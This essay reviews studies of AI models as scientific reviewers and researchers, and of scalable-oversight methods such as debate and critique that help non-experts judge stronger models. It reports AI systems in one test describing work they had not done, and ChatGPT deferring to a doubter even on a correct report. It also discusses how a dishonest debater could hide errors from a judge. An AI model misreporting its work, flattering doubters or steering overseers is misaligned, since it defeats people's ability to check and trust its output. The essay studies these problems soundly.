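Refereeing a paper fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions badly, since a referee seldom learns whether the paper was right. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much its referees agree by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (Dougherty and Kiesler, 2026) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers in 2014. Disagreement over accepted papers matters more to an author, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49.5% of the papers one committee accepted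 in 2014 were rejected by the other, and 50.6% in 2021.

The two 2014 figures are compatible because most submissions are rejected. Together they imply that both committees accepted about 22 papers, both rejected about 101, and they disagreed on 43. If each committee had accepted as many papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 64. The committees therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, mainly on which papers to reject.

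Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, later looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among accepted papers, the referees' quality scores were unrelated to later citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the conference was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the result is what Kahneman and Klein's conditions would predict. A referee can find a missing control or a broken proof by reading the paper, but the paper's importance depends on what other people do with it afterwards.

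The two committees of 2014 made the same decision on about 74% of papers, so an AI reviewer that matches a committee's decisions that often does about as well as another committee. Somebody has to read the AI reviewer's criticisms one by one to find out whether they are any good.

### AI reviewers and the journals' own referees

In May 2026, Kim and colleagues had three AI models review the manuscripts of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals for which the original referee reports were public. The models could read the supplementary files and code and search the web, but could not access the published versions. Then 45 scientists from matching subfields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They marked each criticism as correct or not, rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those that scored above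 0. They also picked the best and worst human referee for each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Average significance of correct ones | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

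The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human referee, but their correct criticisms mattered more. Part of that advantage probably comes from limiting the models to five criticisms each. The human referees had no limit and made nearly nine on average. Some of these were small remarks, which lowered the average importance of their criticisms. However, the scientists chose the best referee for each paper after rating the criticisms, which inflates the human score. The models are also a year old, so the table is more likely to understate how well current systems perform than to overstate it.

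The AI reviewers were especially good at tedious work, such as checking statistical assumptions, comparing the abstract with the results, and reading the code. In a paper on simulating electrons in solids, GPT-5.2 noticed that the main text and the algorithm described the central formula differently. It then used the released code to show why the difference mattered. The scientist who rated this comment was impressed, and admitted that they don't usually read code because it takes too long.

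The models' most common fault was not knowing what a field treats as normal. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail to let outsiders repeat the analysis. That complaint is fair by general standards of open science, but experiments at CERN keep such material inside the collaboration, and a specialist would not expect a paper to include it. This looks like tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, since journals don't print it and every practitioner knows it. An outsider may still be better placed to ask whether CERN's practice is a good one. The models also reported things as missing that were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 said that a study of future air quality in China had ignored a known bias in climate models, although the paper included an equation and several lines of text on correcting it.

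Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same passage in about 21% of comparisons, compared with about 3% for two human referees. A second and third model therefore add fewer new criticisms than a second and third person, as one would expect if models also share their errors. However, one AI reviewer covered 27% of a given human referee's criticisms, about the same as another human (26%). About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing from any human referee, and 82% of those were correct. An editor with three referees would lose little by replacing one with a model, but three models together raised only 46% of the human referees' criticisms.

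These findings depend on the scientists' ratings, so it matters how often the scientists agreed. Pairs of scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms. They agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, but because most criticisms were correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. They agreed on significance 59.9% of the time, against about 42% by chance. On both questions, their agreement was about 30% of the way from chance to full agreement, a measure known as Cohen's kappa. Kim and colleagues prefer another statistic, better suited to lopsided ratings, which shows high agreement on correctness (0.82) but only moderate agreement on significance (0.44). By either statistic, one expert's opinion of how much a flaw matters only weakly predicts another's. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with the scientists about as often as they agreed with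 each other.

### Choosing what to work on

Research taste is the ability to pick good problems and good ways of attacking them. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested one part of it in *TASTE*. They had a model write proposals for AI safety research, asked ten researchers to score them, and asked other models which proposal in each of 92 pairs the researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

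Producing the 77% took several steps. When the researchers first scored the proposals alone, they agreed on 53% of pairs of proposals, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores, and kept only the judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. To estimate human performance, they drew a score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion. This imitates giving each proposal to a different person, so the task differs slightly from the one the models did.

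A short calculation gives a better idea of the gap. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability a. Two researchers then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

This equals 0.77 when a is about 0.87. On the same assumptions, a model that matches the researchers 60% of the time picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. These assumptions may be generous, because nobody carried out the proposals and agreement might reflect shared fashion as much as insight.

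The model's 60% may also be partly luck. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have scored roughly 60% on 92 pairs. Fable 5's rise from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to think for longer is some evidence of real skill. In November Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. So far, models that prove famous theorems have shown almost no ability to predict which proposals these researchers would prefer.

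Models could do badly here for reasons unrelated to taste. They gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions discouraged this. Some also judged the proposals differently when they appeared in the opposite order. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had the resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule gave researchers about six minutes to read and score each proposal and another four to discuss it.

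### Where outcomes can be measured

In the same month, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, from a different group at Anthropic, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents had beaten experienced researchers at AI safety. The agents worked in teams to reduce ten faults, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, in small open models. For up to two days, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score on several public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models.

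For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on these faults spent up to eight hours each devising methods, between them covering seven of the ten. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to reach that point. For three of the faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. The agents did no better or worse when given a human idea to start from.

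The agents had feedback, and their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers submitted their ideas and could not revise them after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues say the comparison is not a direct contest. But it does show how much prompt, clear feedback helps, and agents can now work through more of it in two days than a person could in months.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) made the contest fairer by having the same coding agent run everyone's experiments, so programming skill didn't count. In it, 24 experts and 20 models worked on eight problems in AI development, choosing experiments one after another. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best expert on each problem to reach the same score. The size of that lead is uncertain (the 95% interval for the ratio of the expert's computing to the model's is 1.15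 to 4.37), but even matching the best of several experts on each problem would be impressive. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and the scoring themselves, and they picked problems that give quick results.

Models did well when each attempt was scored on a metric that somebody had already chosen, and badly when they had to decide what was worth attempting. The subject explains little of this contrast with *TASTE*, since all three studies concern AI research.

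### What is left for experts

People chose the measures in both studies where the models did better, and the choice mattered. When Chen and colleagues let agents improve a model on a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. They had to select several benchmarks that tested each fault in different ways, and read samples of each benchmark's questions and answers themselves before using it. Experts did the same kind of work when they picked the predictors for Meehl's formulas.

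Choosing the question seems even harder for models. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, had 19 models propose studies of American politics and compared them with shortened versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist. Graders who didn't know which was which judged the design and the value of the question separately. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Nearly all the leading models of 2026 usually won on design but mostly lost on the value of the question. This second result is less clear because the human graders disagreed about which questions were valuable. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person asked it, in which case there is no fixed standard for a model to meet.

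A much larger comparison supports the same conclusion and partly answers that worry. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the literature up to 2025 in four research areas, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models found the general directions fairly well but fell far behind on concrete approaches, and generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap. When experts in the study compared proposals without knowing their origin, the ones that no human paper resembled fared worst. This suggests that most of these were weaker ideas rather than good ones that researchers had missed, though the experts may have underrated some good ideas that were too strange for them.

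Machines can do part of the work of noticing what is missing. Inc. Russia describes a Carnegie Mellon test in which nine AI systems each attempted 15 open scientific problems. GPT-6 Astra judged the resulting 135 papers and failed 114 of them on scientific integrity, most often because the systems had described work they had not done. A judge that has the logs can catch this by comparing them with the paper. Scientists who reviewed GPT-6 Astra's verdicts agreed with it about the direction of the research every time, but about scientific quality only around two thirds of the time.

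An omission is harder to notice when no record or plan mentions what is missing, such as an experiment that any specialist would have demanded. Analemma ran an automated system that produced 166 machine-learning papers without human help. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 282 reviews of 140 of these papers by volunteers, though two of the named reviewers worked for Analemma. The reviewers thought some papers were strong, but they repeatedly complained of narrow experiments, weak methods and integrity problems. An AI evaluator had screened the proposals before any experiment began, and a second agent had checked that each experiment followed its plan, but a narrow plan could pass both checks. Some of the narrowness was deliberate, because the designers had asked for small, focused papers on a fixed computing budget.

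Nobody has shown that experts are good at judging significance. Referees at NeurIPS could not agree on which papers were best, and neither the 45 scientists nor Hall and Myers's graders agreed much about importance. These judgements are left to experts mainly because there is no measure to replace them, and models that do very well with a measure do poorly without one. It therefore makes sense to ask several experts instead of one, and to let them talk before they decide. In *TASTE*, discussion and a filter for confidence raised agreement from 53% to 68%, even before the filter for large differences in score.

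Novelty depends partly on whether a result has appeared before. This is a matter of fact that a good search can largely settle, although Feng and colleagues found that searching took more effort than checking the mathematics. Novelty also depends on whether the result differs from earlier work in a way that matters, which is again a judgement of significance.

### How an outsider can choose between experts

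Most people who need an expert can't assess one directly. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman described the problem of a novice who hears two experts disagree and lacks the knowledge to follow their arguments. He listed five things the novice can go by: how each expert handles the other's objections, how many other experts agree with each, what credentials each has, what interests might bias each, and how often each has been right before.

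A skilled debater can look like the better expert while being wrong, as Dr Fox's audience found. Agreement among experts is useful evidence only to the extent that they judge independently. If a second expert would endorse the first whether or not the first was right, the endorsement should not change anyone's mind. Credentials depend on the people who awarded them, so those people's judgment has to be assessed too. A stake in the answer is a reason for suspicion, but an expert who has one may still be right.

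Goldman thought an expert's past record was the best of the five sources of evidence, because anybody can later check some claims that only experts could assess when they were made. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculations, for example, but can go outside and see whether an eclipse happens on the afternoon the astronomer predicted.

The public is in the novice's position with respect to the committee of five physicists who hold OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. An outsider could ask who chose the five, whether they read the proof separately before comparing notes, and whether any of them stands to gain from the answer. It would help even more to know how each had judged long proofs that others later confirmed or refuted. Proof checkers are making such records easier to compile, because a mathematician's opinion of a written proof can now be compared with a proof checker's result within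 days.

No comparable record exists for judgements of importance. An expert who predicts that a result will change a field may wait twenty years to find out, and by then it is hard to say what would have proved the prediction wrong.

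## Whether a procedure can make a non-expert an adequate judge

OpenAI gave its Yang–Mills proof to five physicists, but most AI-produced results will never get such expert readers. An editor, an official or a scientist from a neighbouring field will have to judge them instead. Researchers in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, have designed procedures to help such a person reach the verdict an expert would reach.

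A simple way to score a procedure is by how much of the gap between non-experts and experts it closes:

share of gap closed = (assisted − unassisted) / (expert − unassisted)

If non-experts get 50% of a set of questions right alone and 70% with help, and experts get 90% right, the help has closed half the gap.

### How the procedures should work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers, each attacks the other's argument over several rounds, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, because the honest debater could keep narrowing the dispute until it reached a point the judge could check.

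In the aspirin example, a judge who knows no chemistry can't tell whether a yield of 84% is believable. But if a second debater replies that the flask held too little anhydride to make that much, the judge can look up the reaction and compare the amounts of the two ingredients. Debate fails if the dishonest side can spread its error over so many steps that the judge never finds it.

Decomposition breaks a hard question into easier ones and combines the answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the best-known version, iterated amplification, which uses the combined answers to train a model. Small errors add up quickly, so to be 95% sure of a conclusion that needs 20 independent sub-answers, the judge would need each one to be right about 99.7% of the time. Someone also has to think of the right subquestions, and a model whose answers influence what the judge asks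 next can steer the judge away from the weak spot in an argument.

In critique, the simplest of the three procedures, a model lists the faults in an answer and the judge checks them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which such lists helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models also invented flaws. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

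### What debate has done for human judges

The early experiments used questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues reported that human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues reported 88% after a debate, compared with 60% for people with no help. If someone with the story would get nearly every question right, debate in the 2024 study closed about 70% of the gap between that reader and people with no help.

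Much of that gain probably came from debaters quoting passages the judge hadn't seen. Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage shrank when judges could read the story themselves. Someone judging a scientific paper usually has the paper but lacks the knowledge to assess it, so later experiments on factual questions are a better guide.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning either two debating copies of GPT-4o or a single copy. The single copy argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

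*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a lay person judging research. The researchers recruited 507 people for five versions of an experiment on unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words.

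The table sets the expert ceiling at 100%, the score of someone who always matches the answer key. Real experts would score somewhat lower, which would make the shares larger. Experts had checked the key for Rahman and colleagues' claims against journal articles. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements and had no experts check them, so the ceiling there is less certain.

| Study and procedure | Right without help | Right with help | Share of gap closed |
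|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, debate | 60% | 88% | 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 19% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% | None |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 28% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 36% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | None |

Debate helped in both newer studies, but the judges remained far from expert. The 16-point gain in Carro and colleagues' main experiment also probably overstates the benefit. The group that made this gain started at 41%, below the 50% that guessing would give, while the other groups started at 50% to 52%. Some of its rise may be a return to normal after an unlucky start. Another group that read the same kind of debate rose from 52% to 63%, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.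 A gain of about ten points seems more realistic.

Pooling the judges' answers helped more than letting them discuss the question. When Carro and colleagues combined individual answers and gave more weight to confident judges, the groups were right 65% of the time. When judges discussed the question in small groups after reading the debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62%. Discussion had made researchers agree more in *TASTE*, but more agreement doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy. Confidence was a useful signal of accuracy. About 28% of the judgements came from people who were at least 85% sure after the debate, and 75% of those judgements were right.

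Debate has to be compared with taking a model's word, as well as with unaided guessing or with an adviser who is wrong half the time. Five commercial models answered the same questions directly, before reading any debate, and were right between 85% and 93% of the time, so a person who simply asked one of them would have done much better than the judges. The comparison is needed even though oversight exists for cases where nobody yet knows whether to trust the model.

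### Subquestions and critiques

The best test of subquestions on people gave disappointing results. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each person saw GPT-4's answer, knew that such answers were usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of subquestions to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For a Lojban translation, the list began with a question about the exact meanings of two similar verbs.

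People with the list were right 73% of the time, people without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 75%. Unaided, people did only slightly better than chance, and the highest achievable score was close to 100% because experts had verified the answers, so both groups closed a little under half of the gap. But ten people who searched the web without AI also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 of the others.

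This was partly a test of bad subquestions, since experts thought only about 40% of them would help a non-expert. Current models would surely write better ones, but we still don't know whether people would then judge better. Recchia and colleagues also tried a fully automatic version, in which one model split answers into small facts, a program checked each fact by web search, and the model drew a conclusion. It did no better than asking a model directly.

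Critiques have helped more, at least with AI judges. Elasky and colleagues had strong models answer programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and weaker models judge the answers. Adding a critic improved the judging in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A second round of argument added nothing, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit.

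In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and none of the judges was human, but the result fits the aspirin example. If a critic supplies an input that makes a program fail, a non-expert can confirm the failure by running the program. If the critic says only that "the method is unsuitable", the non-expert has to trust one machine over another.

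### Automation bias and anchoring

People tend to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. In *The comfort of automation*, Branda and Ciccozzi describe two forms of this automation bias. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission when they follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. Heavy workloads make the bias worse, and experienced professionals have it too.

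More research does not necessarily correct a non-expert's misplaced confidence in a wrong answer. In Recchia and colleagues' study, freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answers after looking into them, including the wrong answers. This happened even in a group that earned an extra $15 for most questions they got right. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people may have become more confident in the conclusion each time they confirmed one of them.

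Anchoring is the related tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. People have trouble noticing it in themselves because they can't compare their opinion with the one they would have formed otherwise. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) reports a survey of a small group of experts who had worked on a climate assessment with an AI-written first draft. Of the respondents, 31% agreed that the draft had anchored them, 23% disagreed and 46% were neutral. These answers are weak evidence for or against anchoring. A more informative method is to have each judge write down an answer before seeing the machine's, as Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues did.

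*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, October 2026) reports a small study that suggests how anchoring might affect peer review. It proposes that people and AI systems supervise each other's reviews, so that whoever writes a critique doesn't also decide how much it counts. The researchers tried this on one paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025. The original referees had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8 on a scale where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above.

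ChatGPT wrote a critique of the paper without a score, and four researchers used it to rate the paper. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. All four found this easier than ordinary reviewing, and two never opened the paper. Reading the same critique may have drawn them towards the middle, but an editor who saw only the scores might think they had reached a consensus independently. When ChatGPT rated the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8 and found no fault with the critique.

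In the other half of the trial, ChatGPT read the original referees' comments and guessed the scores they implied, without seeing the actual scores. For the referee who had given a 3, it guessed 6 and flagged the comments as superficial, inaccurate and misguided. An editor would want to look into this mismatch, although nobody established whether ChatGPT or the referee was right. Wang and colleagues present the trial as a feasibility study. It involved one paper and four supervisors, and there was no known correct score, so it shows that the procedure can be carried out but not that it improves decisions.

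### Why a person and a model can do worse than the model

In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four questions on similar subjects with help from a chatbot. The chatbot's answer was right on three of each person's four questions. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the conversation, which closed 36% of the gap to a perfect score. If they had accepted the chatbot's answer every time, they would have been right 75% of the time and closed 44% of the gap.

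Their figures show where the four points went. The chatbot's answer was wrong 192 times, and in 72 of these cases the person still ended up with the right one. But people also rejected about 100 of its 576 correct answers. Let m be the share of the model's answers that are right, a the share of its right answers that the person accepts, and b the share of its wrong answers that the person accepts. For two-option questions,

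accuracy of the pair = m·a + (1 − m)·(1 − b)

Here m is 0.75, a is about 0.82 and b is 0.625, which gives 71%. The pair beats the model only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce. This gets harder as models improve. If the model were right 90% of the time and people still rejected 18% of its correct answers, they would lose 16 percentage points and could gain only 10 by correcting every error.

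Some people in the experiment read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, and also did better than the others on questions the chatbot got wrong. The overall difference was not statistically significant, but reading both arguments may make people less likely to agree with the chatbot automatically.

The same pattern appears across many kinds of work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making, while content creation tended to show gains. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person usually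 lowered performance when the AI was better.

Most of the systems in those experiments are now obsolete, and the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at the studies from 2022 and 2023. However, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro and Almaatouq, 2026), an automated version of their analysis that adds new studies as they appear, again found that combinations of humans and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone.

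Experience does not always help people use AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) asked tutors and people with no tutoring experience to judge whether a tutor had praised a student well. Both groups did better with AI advice than without it, but worse than the AI alone. The experienced tutors often overruled correct advice, while the inexperienced participants followed it more consistently and gained more. Following the advice was a good strategy only because the AI was usually right, and a non-expert can't tell when it no longer is.

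A 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues had seemed more encouraging, because people talking to a model beat both the model and people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things that models don't and can tell which things they know. In a trial run for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people were right on 47% of 30 two-option questions but were 64% confident on average. The researchers had picked questions people find difficult, so the gap exaggerates everyday overconfidence.

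### The reviewer who approves everything

Organisations often respond to doubts about AI by promising that a person will approve each result. King warns against keeping that person in the loop only ceremonially, because approval is evidence only if it depends on the result. If the person would have approved a wrong result just as readily, we learn nothing from their approval. So a human in the loop adds assurance only if that person could have reached a different verdict for a good reason.

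Using a and b as before, now for sound and unsound results, and writing s for the share of results that are sound,

P(sound, given approval) = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

A reviewer who approves everything has a = b = 1, and the formula reduces to s. If 90% of results are sound before review, 90% of the approved results are sound. A reviewer who tosses a coin often reaches a different verdict, but a and b are both 0.5, so the figure is still 90%. This is why the argument has to include "for a good reason". The referee described earlier, who approves 95% of sound manuscripts and 40% of unsound ones, raises the figure to 95.5%.

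Non-experts with a single AI adviser do little better than a judge who approves everything. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges ended up siding with the adviser 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found almost the same rates, 82% and 62.5%, with different subjects and models. If 90% of all results were sound, only about 92% of the results such a judge approved would be sound.

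People also did not always have a good reason for disagreeing with the chatbot. In 20 of the 72 cases in which they got past its wrong answer, they did so because it gave the right answer when they asked. In 40, they had caught it contradicting itself or had worked out the answer from what it told them. They therefore caught about one in five of the chatbot's errors by their own questioning, and they would find fewer contradictions if the model made consistent mistakes.

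Wang and colleagues' two supervisors who never opened the paper could have disagreed with how the critique weighed the paper's faults, but they would have had no way to know if the critique had misreported an experiment. An expert in the field can still fail the test because they didn't look at the evidence or had too little time.

Routine approval may make producers more careful because they expect someone to look at their work, but only until they learn that the reviewer never objects. It can also identify who will take the blame for an error, but this doesn't make the error less likely.

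A reviewer who approves a long run of results may still be checking them carefully. If 99% of results are sound, even a perfect reviewer has a 61% chance of approving 50 in a row. Planting results with known errors is a better test, because even a reviewer who catches only 40% of errors has less than a 1% chance of missing all of them if ten are planted. The planted errors should resemble the ones the AI system makes, since a reviewer who spots misplaced decimal points may still approve an unsuitable statistical test.

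## Rules for deciding when a check is enough

A reviewer who would approve anything adds nothing, so it is worth knowing when a result can do without a reviewer. A procedural check can reasonably take the place of an expert if five conditions hold:

1. The artefact captures the whole claim.
2. Test cases have shown how often the check passes a wrong result.
3. The check's errors are independent of the producer's.
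4. Any error that gets through would be cheap or reversible.
5. The author claims nothing about meaning, novelty or importance.

There is a good argument for each condition, but each has exceptions. The exceptions matter because a rule that is too strict wastes experts' time on results that don't need their review.

### The conditions and their exceptions

A check's verdict applies only to the artefact, so it can't support any part of the claim that the artefact leaves out. Eigner and colleagues list what must match between the claim and the artefact: the objects, the hypotheses, the order of phrases such as "for every" and "there exists", every number in the conclusion, and the assumption that everything the claim names exists. In statistics, the population, the test and any correction for multiple comparisons must match too.

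But this condition applies only to accepting a claim. An artefact can refute a claim while capturing almost none of it. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n holds from n = 0 to n = 39, but testing only n = 40 refutes it, because the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

Passing a check, like getting a reviewer's approval, is good evidence that a result is right only if wrong results seldom pass. Without test cases, nobody knows how often they do. The exception is a check simple enough for people to inspect, such as Lean's kernel, which mathematicians trust without counting how many false theorems it accepts.

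Independence matters because correlated errors remove much of a check's value, as the two-checker formula shows. But a check that never passes a wrong result doesn't need to be independent of the program that produced the result. If a program reports that 8,633 = 89 × 97, the same program can safely confirm it by multiplying, as long as the arithmetic is exact. Eigner and colleagues use this idea for some inequalities between matrices. An approximate solver proposes a certificate, a program rounds it to exact fractions, and Lean checks the exact version.

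The condition about harm is there because a fallible check will eventually pass an error. If the error would waste an afternoon and could then be undone, accepting the result is better than paying an expert to read it. A more harmful error can also be an acceptable risk if it is unlikely enough. Many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, so accepting a false proof of it would do a lot of damage, but the formal check of the November 2026 proof, which separate checkers confirmed, is still enough to establish that the hypothesis is true. An error that is easy to reverse can do harm for a long time if nobody notices it. Correcting a boiling point takes a minute, but the wrong ones that Sebastian Pios found had been in a standard database for decades. The decision should therefore rest on an estimate of the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do, including the harm to whatever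 other people build on it before anyone finds out.

The last condition is needed because no fixed rule can decide whether a result is important. Novelty is a partial exception, because an author can restate it as a claim that a program can check. For example, "this is a new material" can become "no entry in this crystal database on 1 December has this structure." Authors who want to rely on a check alone can often do so by claiming less. Whether science also needs people who understand its results and choose its direction is a separate question.

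### Testing a check on known errors

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a way to make test cases that serve the same purpose as the known weights used to calibrate a balance. It uses a laboratory report on making adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon, from cyclohexene and hydrogen peroxide. In the correct version, 2.23 g of cyclohexene gives 2.20 g of product, a yield of 55.5%. Lavinda wrote five more versions, each with one intended error, and gave all six to the free version of ChatGPT in July 2026. In each conversation, Lavinda first asked for an ordinary evaluation, then wrote that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, and finally asked for a line-by-line audit.

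When first asked, ChatGPT caught three of the five errors: a product mass that implied a yield of 121%, a melting point 18 degrees too low, and a misidentified infrared signal. It missed the version with far too little peroxide and the one that listed 2.75 litres of cyclohexene instead of 2.75 ml. The peroxide error is the same kind as the missing anhydride in the aspirin example, since the listed amount of peroxide could make at most 0.82 g of product and the report claimed 2.20 g. ChatGPT found both missed errors after it was told of the teaching assistant's doubts, and the audit found nothing more.

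The correct version of the report shows that asking "are you sure?" has a drawback, which the faulty versions alone would not have revealed. ChatGPT began all six of its second replies by accepting that the teaching assistant might well be right, including its reply about the correct report. In that reply it kept the right yield, but later raised a false problem by calling the melting point "almost too good" for such a yield.

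A check can also catch an error without correcting it properly. When ChatGPT used the 2.75 litres as written, it calculated that the peroxide would run out first and that the yield would be 51.2%. It still gave 51.2% after it had identified the wrong unit. With 2.75 ml, the cyclohexene runs out first and the yield is 55.5%. A student who accepted ChatGPT's yield as well as its objection to the unit would have introduced a new error.

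The sample is very small. Lavinda ran each version once, used a single reaction, and scored the replies knowing which version each belonged to. Three catches out of five are compatible with a true catch rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. Even five out of five would leave room for a false-pass rate of up to 45%. When a check catches all n planted errors, the upper limit on its false-pass rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly

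3 / n

A checker would therefore have to catch every one of about 300 planted errors to show that it misses fewer than 1% of errors. The method is sound, but a trial with five planted errors is too small to rate a checker.

### What regulators use

Regulators already adjust the amount of checking to the stakes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed such a rule in a draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). C&M Health Law's *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility* (2025) notes that the draft was the agency's first proposed guidance on AI in drug development.

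Under the draft, a company first states the question that an AI model will help to answer and the model's context of use, meaning exactly what the model will do and what other evidence there will be. The company then rates the model's risk, which has two parts. Model influence is how much weight the model's output carries compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the harm from a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more the company must do to show that the model is credible.

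In one of the draft's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model picks which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for a day. Influence and consequence are both high, since the model alone decides and a mistake could kill someone. In another example, a model inspects how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A wrong volume could also do serious harm, but the manufacturer measures a sample of the vials before releasing the batch, so the model has less influence.

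Both terms come from V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) for computer models of medical devices. It lists 13 factors that make a model credible, such as how large its numerical errors are and how closely the validation tests resemble the intended use. The team sets a goal for each factor in proportion to the model's risk. The standard gives no numerical thresholds, so two competent teams could set different goals for the same model.

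Model influence is a useful addition to the five conditions. An error does harm only to the extent that somebody relies on the result, so a fallible check can be enough if independent evidence would expose its mistakes. A gauge that shares the camera's calibration error is not independent, so measuring sample vials with it would only appear to lower the model's influence.

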